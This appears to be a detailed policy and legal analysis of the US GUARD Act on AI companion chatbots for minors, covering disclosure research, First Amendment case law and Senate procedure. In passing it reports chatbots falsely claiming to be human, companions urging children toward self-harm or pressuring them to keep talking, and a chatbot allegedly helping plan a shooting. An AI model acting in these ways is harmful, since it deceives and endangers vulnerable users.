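More detailed warnings can reduce trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either a standard footer saying AI can make mistakes or a series of cards explaining particular risks with examples. All then read the same five health conversations. Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the footer and 2.73 with the cards, and cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did.

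The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and they didn't change people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for emotional companionship. The bill's services notice looks more like the footer than the cards, which participants had to view for at least five seconds and rate for importance. Because everyone saw at least the footer, the experiment can't show whether a footer is better than nothing.

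*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a student study with 52 respondents, found that the placement of a disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. This is weak evidence, partly because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5.

Changing how a chatbot talks may do more than adding a notice. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about being ignored in a school project. In one, the chatbot said it cared and would always be there. In the other, it said AI doesn't experience feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. The children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the neutral one 2.83. They also trusted the warm one more, but the difference in perceived helpfulness was not statistically significant.

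About 67 percent of the children who expressed a view preferred the warm chatbot, 14 percent preferred the neutral one, and the rest liked both equally. Those who preferred the warm one tended to have poorer family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the neutral one. The children only read the conversations. The study also can't isolate the effect of a chatbot admitting it has no feelings, because the two chatbots differed in tone as well as disclosure. Under the bill, a company could display the AI notice and leave the warm language unchanged.

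### Users who already know

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that frequent reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think people confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder could encourage someone to confide more and become more attached. It could also make an isolated person feel lonelier by pointing out that their only source of support isn't human. In the most extreme cases, they warn, someone might want to die to join the chatbot.

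They based this on studies of people who use companions, not on an experiment with reminders, so nobody knows how often it would happen. Their warning also applies more to the 30-minute reminder, and to similar rules in New York and California, than to a single notice at the start. But the notice about services would still recur, and in the middle of a conversation about grief, a reminder that the chatbot provides no psychological services could feel like a rejection, though it might also prompt someone to find a therapist.

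Other research supports the premise that knowing a chatbot is artificial doesn't prevent attachment to it. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that these conversations mattered emotionally to users even though they knew the conversations were artificial. Character.AI told Sewell Setzer, in a line above his chats, that everything the characters said was made up, so an AI notice would mostly have repeated that. Adam Raine also seems to have known that ChatGPT was software.

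Some users lose track of the fact that a chatbot isn't a person. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a companion user who said the attachment had once grown "to a borderline delusional level," and that the characters had seemed more real and sentient than intended. A notice might help someone like that, especially early on.

The rule against chatbots claiming to be human would probably help more than the AI notice. In August 2025, Reuters reported on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment who set out to meet a Meta chatbot after it had repeatedly assured him it was real. He fell on the way and later died. The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The bill's notice would have added little unless it stayed visible, while the rule against claiming to be human much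 more directly addresses the false assurances he received.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law dictates what someone must say, courts usually require that it serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest, a test that few laws pass. Courts can apply an easier test to factual disclosures about a product or service.

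That test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. A state can compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lower courts disagree about how far the test extends beyond advertising.

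*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed how such a rule can fail in court. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services, not the centers' own, and because abortion is controversial.

California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no license. The Court found that this rule would probably fail even the easier test. It called California's justification "purely hypothetical" and found the notice too burdensome, since a two-word billboard might have to carry a 29-word statement in up to 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

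The AI notice fits that description well because it is true, short and about the company's own product. Its main weakness is that a company could cite Rauchfleisch and Jungherr to argue that almost nobody is deceived. The government could answer that the few who are deceived may be the most vulnerable, and that one line on a screen is a small burden.

The rules against chatbots posing as humans or licensed professionals are even safer legally, at least outside fiction, because the government can generally punish businesses for misleading customers about what they are selling.

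The services notice is the most open to legal challenge of the four. It would be false for some clinics' chatbots, and arguably misleading from an assistant that has just given sound medical advice. Its advice to consult a professional is a recommendation rather than a fact. The notice would also interrupt conversations unrelated to medicine, law or money, and read aloud on a speaker, it would be nearly as long as the statement that troubled the Court in *NIFLA*.

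The sponsors could make the notice that a chatbot "is not a licensed professional" much easier to defend by requiring it only when a conversation turns to health, law, money or emotional distress. The notice would be true of almost every product, and the narrower requirement would probably also work better, since Zhou and colleagues found that warnings about the subject at hand reduced trust more than general ones.

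The disclosure most likely to change behavior might be harder to defend in court. In the political experiment, people became more resistant to the chatbot when they learned what it was trying to do. A companion chatbot's equivalent might be a notice that the company designed the character to keep users talking. Many companies would dispute that description, and a court might then decide that it wasn't "uncontroversial."

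## Whether the First Amendment allows the bill

Courts would probably judge the bill's ban on AI companions for minors more strictly than its disclosure rules, because the ban stops conversations altogether. Under current Supreme Court precedent, courts seem more likely to strike down the ban than uphold it, and they would probably strike down the age checks with it. The criminal offenses have a better chance of being upheld, particularly the one on suicide and violence. These predictions are uncertain because no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's words count as speech.

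### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," but courts don't strike down every law that affects speech. They first choose which test a law must pass, and that choice often determines whether they uphold it.

Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law restricts protected speech because of its subject or message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Intermediate scrutiny usually applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to what people are saying. The government then needs to show only that the law serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

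Courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to a city's ban on loudspeakers after 10 p.m. and would probably uphold it. If the city banned loudspeakers only for criticism of the mayor, courts would apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike down the ban. A law that doesn't restrict speech at all usually needs only a rational basis.

### The case against the ban

ITIF argues that the bill is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts "a wide swath of speech and is not content-neutral." EFF says the reported text burdens "the right to speak, read, and interact online." A full legal challenge would go roughly like this:

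1. Conversations with AI companions are protected speech.
2. Minors have a First Amendment right to take part in them.
3. The bill restricts these conversations because of their content, so strict scrutiny applies.
4. Less restrictive measures could protect minors.
5. The ban is therefore unconstitutional, and so are the age checks that enforce it.

If companion conversations aren't speech, the First Amendment challenge fails immediately. If they are speech but the bill is content-neutral, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny, and it would matter much less whether Congress could have used a less restrictive measure.

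### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The best-known ruling on whether chatbot output is speech left the question open. In May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage." She said the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. But she let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment rights, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of her customers.

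Conway only declined to rule that chatbot outputs are protected speech. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, overstated the ruling when it wrote that they "are not protected speech." Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request. The case settled without an appeals court deciding the question.

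Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called Conway's doubt plainly wrong, because stringing words together is what speech is. In Goldman's view, she could more reasonably have asked who was speaking. The chatbot itself has no constitutional rights, but three kinds of rights might protect the conversation:

- **The company's right to speak.** Its employees train the model, write its instructions and may design its characters, much as a game studio designs a game. This claim is weaker for a reply that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw.
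- **The user's right to speak.** A teenager who writes half of a fantasy story is expressing something, whoever or whatever writes the other half.
- **The user's right to receive speech.** In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist publications from abroad without first having to request them from the post office. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, not the foreign publishers'.

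Many opponents of First Amendment protection base their argument on intention. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) cites a 2021 paper by four AI researchers who argued that language models combine words according to probabilities, without meaning to communicate anything. This is a serious objection to the company's claim but a much weaker one to the user's, because the user does mean something and may learn from the reply whether or not the software meant it.

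EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in a brief in Garcia's case that if the First Amendment didn't protect chatbot output at all, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, makes a similar argument against letting the government decide what AI may say. That danger is a good reason to protect chatbot output in general, but it doesn't show that a companion chatbot's declarations of love deserve as much protection as its political commentary.

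Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the bill on roughly that ground. He told Medill News Service that AI companies would copy the arguments that had worked for social media companies, but that the two weren't "analogous at all." He said chatbots have "more of a diluted" speech interest. Another argument for his view is that a companion ban cuts a teenager off only from software, leaving them free to discuss any subject with people or ordinary chatbots, while a social media ban cuts them off from millions of people.

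A ruling on social media feeds gives Thayer some support. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law that restricts personalized feeds for minors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Davila wrote that such a feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests and not an expressive message. A companion that agrees with everything a teenager says is only partly comparable, because it composes sentences, while a feed ranks posts that other people wrote.

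Columbia Journalism Review reported in July that courts had given no definitive guidance. A lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University may provide some. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a victim's widow had asked a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defense. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. The case concerns compensation for one alleged harm, so OpenAI could lose without a court deciding that Congress may bar minors from AI companions.

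A court reviewing the GUARD Act would probably find that conversations with companion chatbots include at least some protected speech. The most likely basis is the rights of users, though Goldman was uncomfortable relying on a right to receive words that had allegedly addicted a child and contributed to his death.

### Violent video games and pornography

The Supreme Court has decided two cases that point in different directions for the companion ban.

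In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California law that fined stores up to $1,000 for selling or renting certain violent video games to minors. Five justices joined an opinion applying strict scrutiny. They held that games are speech even though players interact with them, and that states can't create a new category of speech to keep from children. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, not that the games caused harm.

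In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6-3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that states may already keep such material from minors and that adults have no right to avoid an age check that enforces a valid limit. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to speech that was lawful for them.

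| | *Brown* | *Paxton* | The bill's companion ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What minors lose | Violent games | Sexual material harmful to minors | Conversations that simulate a relationship |
| Could a state already withhold it from minors? | No | Yes | Only the obscene part |
| Test | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Probably strict scrutiny |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld | No ruling |

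The companion ban looks more like the California law in *Brown* than the Texas law in *Paxton*, because it covers characters that aren't obscene, such as one that comforts a 16-year-old after a breakup or one that plays a dragon. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argued from *Brown* that Judge Conway should have recognized chatbot output as speech. If Congress barred minors only from sexual companions, the government could rely much more heavily on *Paxton*.

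Defenders could still argue that AI companions differ from the video games in *Brown*. A studio finishes a game before selling it, but a companion adapts to one child's weaknesses for months and may pressure the child to stay in the conversation. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the majority's reasoning, warned against assuming that new interactive technology is just like older media. The argument is strongest for products that use guilt or threats to keep children talking, but the bill also bars minors from companions that use neither.

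Calling a product addictive may not remove its First Amendment protection either. Goldman quotes the court in *Angelilli v. Activision*, a case about allegedly addictive games, as saying that First Amendment protections "do not disappear simply because expression is impactful."

The GUARD Act also treats parents differently from the law in *Brown*. California let parents buy violent games for their children, which led the Court to doubt that the state really considered the games dangerous. The GUARD Act avoids that inconsistency by being stricter, since it has no procedure for parents to consent. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Brown*, argued that people have no constitutional right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Even his theory supports a law requiring parental consent better than one that overrides parents who approve.

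### Whether the ban depends on content

Defenders of the ban can argue that it regulates how a chatbot behaves, not what it discusses. The ban covers a companion that talks only about chess if it acts like a close friend, but allows an ordinary chatbot to discuss love, grief or politics with a child. A court that accepted this argument might apply intermediate scrutiny, which the ban would have a good chance of surviving.

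A chatbot behaves like a friend mainly through its words. The same software can write "The answer is 12" and "I missed you today," but only the second suggests affection, so someone enforcing the law would have to read the conversation to tell whether it expressed attachment or involved emotional disclosures.

The bill's findings also weaken the argument that it is content-neutral. The text the Senate printed in May cites companions' ability to spread "harmful or sexually explicit content" as a reason for the law. Another finding, about manipulation that exploits children's developmental vulnerabilities, is easier to defend as a concern about methods. A court could reasonably rule either way, but strict scrutiny seems more likely because the definition depends so heavily on the meaning of words.

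### Whether narrower measures would work

Under strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why it banned every companion for every minor instead of regulating the dangerous ones. ITIF suggests better parental controls and more transparency about the kinds of conversations companions might have with children. Congress could also forbid companions from sending minors sexual content or pressuring them to keep chatting, and require them to respond safely when a child mentions suicide.

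The Court struck down a law because of an alternative like these in *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Congress had required cable companies to either fully scramble sexual channels or show them only late at night. Companies could instead block the channels for any household that asked, and the government had not shown that this would fail.

The government could answer that filters and parental controls have already failed, citing Character.AI's experience and Jane Doe's account of her son. A court could still ask why Congress didn't allow a companion chatbot built for teenagers and tested before release.

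The government would also have a problem proving causation. In *Brown*, the Court made the state bear the risk of uncertain evidence, and no study has shown that companions cause suicide or lasting harm among minors generally. The government could argue that messages urging a particular child toward self-harm are more direct evidence than anything California had about games. That argument supports a rule against such messages more than a ban on all companions.

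### Rulings on state laws

Lower courts disagree about how far states can go in limiting minors' use of social media.

| State law | Main restriction | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No accounts under 14 on some platforms; parental consent at 14 and 15 | An appeals court allowed enforcement in November 2025, finding that the law probably met intermediate scrutiny |
| Virginia | One hour a day by default for under-16s | A judge blocked enforcement in February 2026 |
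| Ohio | Parental consent for under-16s | An appeals court upheld the law under strict scrutiny in June 2026 |
| Nebraska | Age checks, and parental consent for under-18s | A judge blocked both in June 2026 |
| California | No personalized "addictive" feeds for minors without parental consent | A judge refused to block the restriction in August 2026 |

Most of these rulings are preliminary. The Virginia judge found only that the challenge was likely to succeed, as Kalau (2026) emphasized in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*. The Nebraska judge let stand a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). That ruling fits ITIF's argument that helping parents supervise is less restrictive than keeping children out.

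The Ohio decision is the most encouraging for the GUARD Act's defenders, because the state won 2-1 under the hardest test. But Ohio's law lets parents consent, so a court could uphold it and still strike down the GUARD Act's companion ban. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, accuse the majority in the Ohio case of relying on cherry-picked horror stories and ignoring evidence that the effects of social media are more complicated. They also think the decision confirms that *Paxton* would be applied beyond pornography.

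Florida's rule for children under 14 is closer to the GUARD Act because parents can't override it. The ruling on Florida's law also favors the bill's defenders, but a ban that ends at 14 is much easier to justify than one that also covers 17-year-olds. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

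No court appears to have ruled yet on a First Amendment challenge to a state law about companion chatbots. The nearest recent case involves image generators. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on technology for making nude images of people, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images. Those images injure the people they depict, so the ruling offers little guidance on a conversation between one user and a fictional character.

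In November 2026, NetChoice sued New York over its law on addictive feeds and also challenged a Vermont law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). A separate New York law limiting minors' access to AI chatbots takes effect on January 1, 2027. A challenge to that law could give Congress a better idea of how courts would treat the GUARD Act.

### The age checks

If the companion ban is constitutional, the age checks have a good chance of being constitutional too. A company can't exclude minors without identifying them, and *Paxton* treats age verification as an ordinary way to enforce a valid age limit.

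Adults could still argue that the burden is heavier than in *Paxton*. They would have to create an account and prove their age repeatedly, for conversations that may be far more private than visiting a website. The Texas law also forbade the companies checking ages from keeping identifying information, while the GUARD Act lets them keep it for as long as reasonably necessary. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Medill that age verification becomes identity verification and could discourage anonymous speech about politics or medical problems. She described checks on everyone who uses a chatbot, as the introduced text required, but her concern still applies to adults who use AI companions.

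Congress could make the bill easier to defend by requiring companies to delete identity documents immediately and to offer a method that proves only that someone is an adult. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government wouldn't have to choose the least intrusive method, but these changes would help avoid exposing adults' identities unnecessarily.

If the ban is unconstitutional, the government would have little reason to make adults prove their age. The age checks alone would also keep minors out, because section 5 requires proof of adulthood to open a companion account or unfreeze an existing one. A court that struck down only section 6 would therefore leave most of the ban in place.

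### The criminal offenses

The sexual-content offense is very likely constitutional where it covers obscene material, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Since 1968, the Supreme Court has also let states keep some sexual material from minors even if adults may have it. The Texas law in *Paxton* followed this approach by covering only material that lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

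Unlike the Texas law, the GUARD Act has no exception for material with serious value, so it could cover a sex scene in a teenager's serious novel. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because the ban had no such exception. The GUARD Act is more precise because it lists the acts that count as sexually explicit conduct and requires knowledge or recklessness. Even so, a court might block its use against non-obscene fiction while allowing prosecution of a company that knowingly let its chatbot draw a child into sexual role play. Adding the Texas law's serious-value test would mostly solve the problem.

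The suicide and violence offense is probably safer. State courts have dealt with similar questions about people:

- In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court considered the case of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who had urged strangers to kill themselves online. It struck down the state's bans on encouraging and advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide.
- In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction for pressuring her boyfriend to kill himself. It rejected her First Amendment defense.

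The bill as introduced covered encouraging and promoting suicide, so it had much the same weakness as the Minnesota bans. The committee's wording, "solicits, induces, or coerces," is closer to the pressure in Carter's case.

A company could object that, unlike Carter, it didn't intend the message. The government must normally prove intent to punish someone for inciting violence, but the bill requires only recklessness. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court accepted recklessness for threats but indicated that incitement requires more. The government would have to argue that knowingly offering children a chatbot that urges them to kill themselves is more like selling a dangerous product than giving an inflammatory speech. That argument is persuasive against a company that ignored repeated warnings, but much less so against one whose safeguards failed unexpectedly.

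### The declared interest and the severability clause

Both versions of the bill declare that protecting children from chatbots or companions that simulate human interaction "without accountability" is "a compelling governmental interest." The bill includes this phrase because strict scrutiny requires such an interest. A declaration alone doesn't satisfy the test, but courts often give some weight to Congress's findings, especially when hearings and studies support them.

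The declaration probably adds little, because courts already accept that the government has a compelling interest in protecting children's physical and psychological health. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that interest but struck down a ban on indecent, non-obscene sexual telephone messages because the ban was too broad. The GUARD Act would face the same difficulty. Its findings cite no studies and don't explain why Congress rejected narrower measures. The phrase "without accountability" might help a challenger, who could argue that Congress should make companies accountable before it bans their products.

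The committee also added a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court found one provision unconstitutional. The disclosure rules and the offense about suicide could survive if the companion ban were struck down. The clause also applies when only some uses of a provision are unconstitutional, so a court could exempt tutors or storytelling apps and leave the ban in place for other companions. Courts usually respect such clauses, but they won't rewrite a law to make it constitutional, and the age checks and the ban would be hard to separate.

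### Vagueness and overbreadth

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials too much freedom to decide when it applies. A ban on "disturbing chatbots" would be vague, for example. A law is overbroad if it covers too much protected speech, even if its meaning is clear. A ban on all chatbots that mention death would be overbroad.

EFF called the definitions of a chatbot and a companion in the original bill "imprecise and unconstitutionally overbroad." The committee's narrower definition of a companion is much less overbroad, but it is still vague about when a general assistant becomes one. In *Brown*, Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck down the California law because it didn't clearly identify which games it covered.

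Character.AI would have trouble arguing that the bill is vague, since its characters clearly meet the definition. Courts generally don't let a company argue that a law is vague for others when the law plainly covers its own conduct. A company that sells a friendly chatbot for learning languages would be a better challenger, because it could show that it can't tell whether it must exclude minors and that a wrong guess could cost $250,000 per violation.

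The crimes don't use the companion definition, so its vagueness wouldn't affect them. They require knowledge or recklessness, which gives companies some protection against punishment for an honest misunderstanding. Courts could also interpret the verbs in the suicide and violence offense narrowly. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected an overbreadth challenge to a ban on encouraging or inducing illegal immigration, because it read those words in their criminal-law sense of soliciting or helping someone break the law.

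A challenger who wants to strike down the whole companion ban, not just its use against one product, also has to address the ban's constitutional applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a law's unconstitutional applications must substantially outweigh its constitutional ones for such a challenge to succeed. An appeals court lifted an earlier order against Mississippi's law because the trial judge hadn't made that comparison. The government could cite sexually explicit companions as products the ban can lawfully cover, while challengers could cite tutors, storytellers and companions that help teenagers practice conversation as products it can't. Nobody has counted how many companions fall into each group, so a court might prefer to start with one company's product.

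## The bill's path through Congress and the competing proposals

The Senate appears to have taken no action on the GUARD Act since May 11, 2026, when the Judiciary Committee reported it. By early December there was no news of a floor vote, a failed request for one, or an agreement to attach the text to another bill. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then lapses. Senators have introduced several competing chatbot bills, the House has passed its own chatbot rules, and states have enacted laws that Congress could leave in place or override.

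### From introduction to the Senate calendar

Sen. Josh Hawley introduced the bill on October 28, 2025, with four cosponsors. By December 10 it had eleven, according to his office's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The new supporters ranged from Tom Cotton of Arkansas, a conservative Republican, to Peter Welch of Vermont, a liberal Democrat. Eight more senators, six of them Democrats, had joined by the time the committee reported the bill and it became No. 406 on the Senate calendar.

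Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced the House companion, H.R. 8623, on the day of the committee vote. The House referred it to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither appears to have acted on it. The companion's printed text still follows the October 2025 version, with age checks for every chatbot and lower penalties. If the Senate passed its version, the House could vote on that instead of its own, so the differences between the two need not block the bill.

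After the committee vote, Hawley demanded that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, bring the bill to the floor immediately and threatened to force the issue, Koch reported.

### Why a popular bill can wait for months

Hawley could most easily force the issue by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the bill, though any senator could block this without giving a reason. The request would still help Hawley because any opponent would have to object in public. Senators often tell their leaders privately that they would object, which can keep a bill off the floor without voters learning who blocked it.

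Two other AI bills failed this way in the fall of 2026. Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsors the GUARD Act, though two of Warner's less contentious bills passed the Senate. Cruz may well object to the GUARD Act too. He voted for it in committee but asked for revisions immediately afterward, and he is the lead sponsor of a competing bill.

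The alternative is a full debate, which uses up floor time. Suppose Thune moved to take up the bill and, on a Monday, filed a motion to end debate on that step. The Senate normally couldn't vote on ending debate until Wednesday, and opponents could then insist on up to 30 more hours. Thune might have to repeat the process to end debate on the bill itself. One determined opponent could therefore tie up the Senate for more than a week, even if 90 senators supported the bill. A majority leader has to weigh that time against nominations, spending bills and other business.

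In September, GUARD Act sponsors Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill to create a federal program for assessing and monitoring AI systems, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They had good reason to push that bill then, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. But their request gave leaders another Hawley-Blumenthal AI bill to consider in a short session.

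### The defense bill

Sponsors who can't get floor time often try to attach their bill to one that has to pass. They usually choose the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

Hawley has already used this route for other legislation, written with Dick Durbin, that would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported on November 17 that this legislation was in the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill, a package of changes assembled by the senators in charge of the bill. The report doesn't mention the GUARD Act, which suggests that its sponsors hadn't secured a place for it by then.

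Adding the GUARD Act to the defense bill this late would be difficult. The House and Senate have to agree on a single version, so negotiators from both chambers would have to accept a ban that the House has never considered in committee. They could more easily accept a smaller piece of the GUARD Act, such as the rule against chatbots claiming to be human, but that would leave out most of what the sponsors want.

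On November 16, Hawley and Durbin also introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed before a dispute in cases where a minor was harmed online. The GUARD Act does not address these agreements. Jane Doe, whose son injured himself after using Character.AI, testified in 2025 that the company had forced her case into arbitration. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told the subcommittee that letting victims sue achieves little if companies can move their cases into secret arbitration, Mollenkamp reported.

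### What happens if this Congress runs out

If the bill lapses in January, Hawley can reintroduce it in the new Congress under a new number. The 22-0 vote won't carry over, so the new bill would have to go through committee again. The sponsors would still have a text that every member of the committee was willing to advance, and the committee could approve it quickly if its leaders wanted to. The sponsors could also use the delay to fix drafting problems, such as the missing definition of a conversation.

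One of the bill's more influential supporters won't be there. Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, is retiring in January.

The House might be a bigger obstacle than the Senate. The Senate passed a bill in January 2026 that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes, and by mid-November the House still hadn't taken it up, Mollenkamp reported. Speaker Mike Johnson also signaled in September that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week election recess, according to Solender. The GUARD Act seems very unlikely to become law before January 3, because both chambers would have to move much faster on it than they have on similar bills.

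### The competing bills

The main competing proposals would let minors keep using chatbots but regulate how chatbots interact with them. The table compares these proposals with the GUARD Act's reported text.

| Bill | Could minors use AI companions? | Parents' role | Other main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | No | None | Age checks for companions; disclosures and criminal offenses for all chatbots |
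| CHATBOT Act (Cruz and Schatz) | Yes | Consent before a teenager opens an account; family accounts; alerts about suicidal messages | Protective default settings; reasonable efforts to block obscene material and content that facilitates suicidal thoughts |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis and Schiff) | Apparently yes | More control and information | Safety and privacy rules for chatbot companies |
| Kim-Husted bill | Yes, but without romantic interactions | Companies must provide parental safeguards | No encouraging self-harm |
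| SAFE BOTS Act (House package) | Yes | Not its main concern | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI; advice to take a break after three hours; no posing as a licensed professional |

John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23. The bill is partly a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill specifically about AI companion chatbots on July 30 (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

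The Kim-Husted bill targets some of the worst behavior described in the families' lawsuits without removing companions altogether. A character could still help a 16-year-old practice for a job interview or play a dragon in a story, but it couldn't play the teenager's girlfriend. The bill's weakness is that it relies on the company's software to recognize romance and self-harm in every conversation. Character.AI had already tried stricter filters before it decided to remove open-ended chat for minors.

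The CHATBOT Act might have done more for Adam Raine than the GUARD Act would. It covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, so nobody would have to decide whether ChatGPT had become a companion. It would require the company to refer a suicidal teenager to crisis resources and to notify the parents if the teenager's account was connected to a family account. ChatGPT gave Adam hotline information, but his father testified that OpenAI never contacted his parents. An alert could have reached them in time to intervene, but only if Adam had used a connected account and the system had recognized the danger. Some teenagers would also stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it might tell their parents.

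Any rule about minors also depends on knowing who is a minor. A parental-consent rule doesn't protect a 14-year-old who signs up as an adult unless the company can tell. The GUARD Act's age checks would catch more of these users, but they would also require adults to prove their age. A consent rule also requires proof that the person giving consent is the child's parent.

The bills are harder to compare on penalties and state law. The GUARD Act sets maximum penalties of $250,000 and preserves state laws that are at least as protective. Cruz mentioned neither subject when he described the CHATBOT Act to the Commerce Committee in August. House negotiators revised the larger package containing the SAFE BOTS Act partly because Democrats were concerned about privacy and the effect on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

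Congress could combine these bills by barring minors from companions under the GUARD Act and applying the CHATBOT Act's family accounts to every other chatbot. The two bills conflict mainly over whether a parent may approve a minor's use of a companion. Schiff voted for the GUARD Act in committee and also sponsored the CHATBOT Act and, later, the SAFE KIDS Act. His record suggests that some senators care more about passing a chatbot law than about which one passes.

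### What the Commerce Committee advanced in August

The Senate Commerce Committee approved four children's online safety bills by voice vote on August 5, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Three of them concern AI:

- **The CHATBOT Act.** Besides the family accounts and alerts, the bill would let parents limit how long their children use chatbots and turn off push notifications and reward features, as Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, explained. The committee also adopted two amendments from Kim, a week after he had introduced his own bill.
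- **The Youth AI Privacy Act.** Ed Markey's bill would prohibit advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can use what a minor has told it.
- **The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act.** This would order a study of the risks of AI toys and a plan from two federal agencies, so it would impose few immediate duties on companies.

The fourth was the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which mainly covers social media, games and video services.

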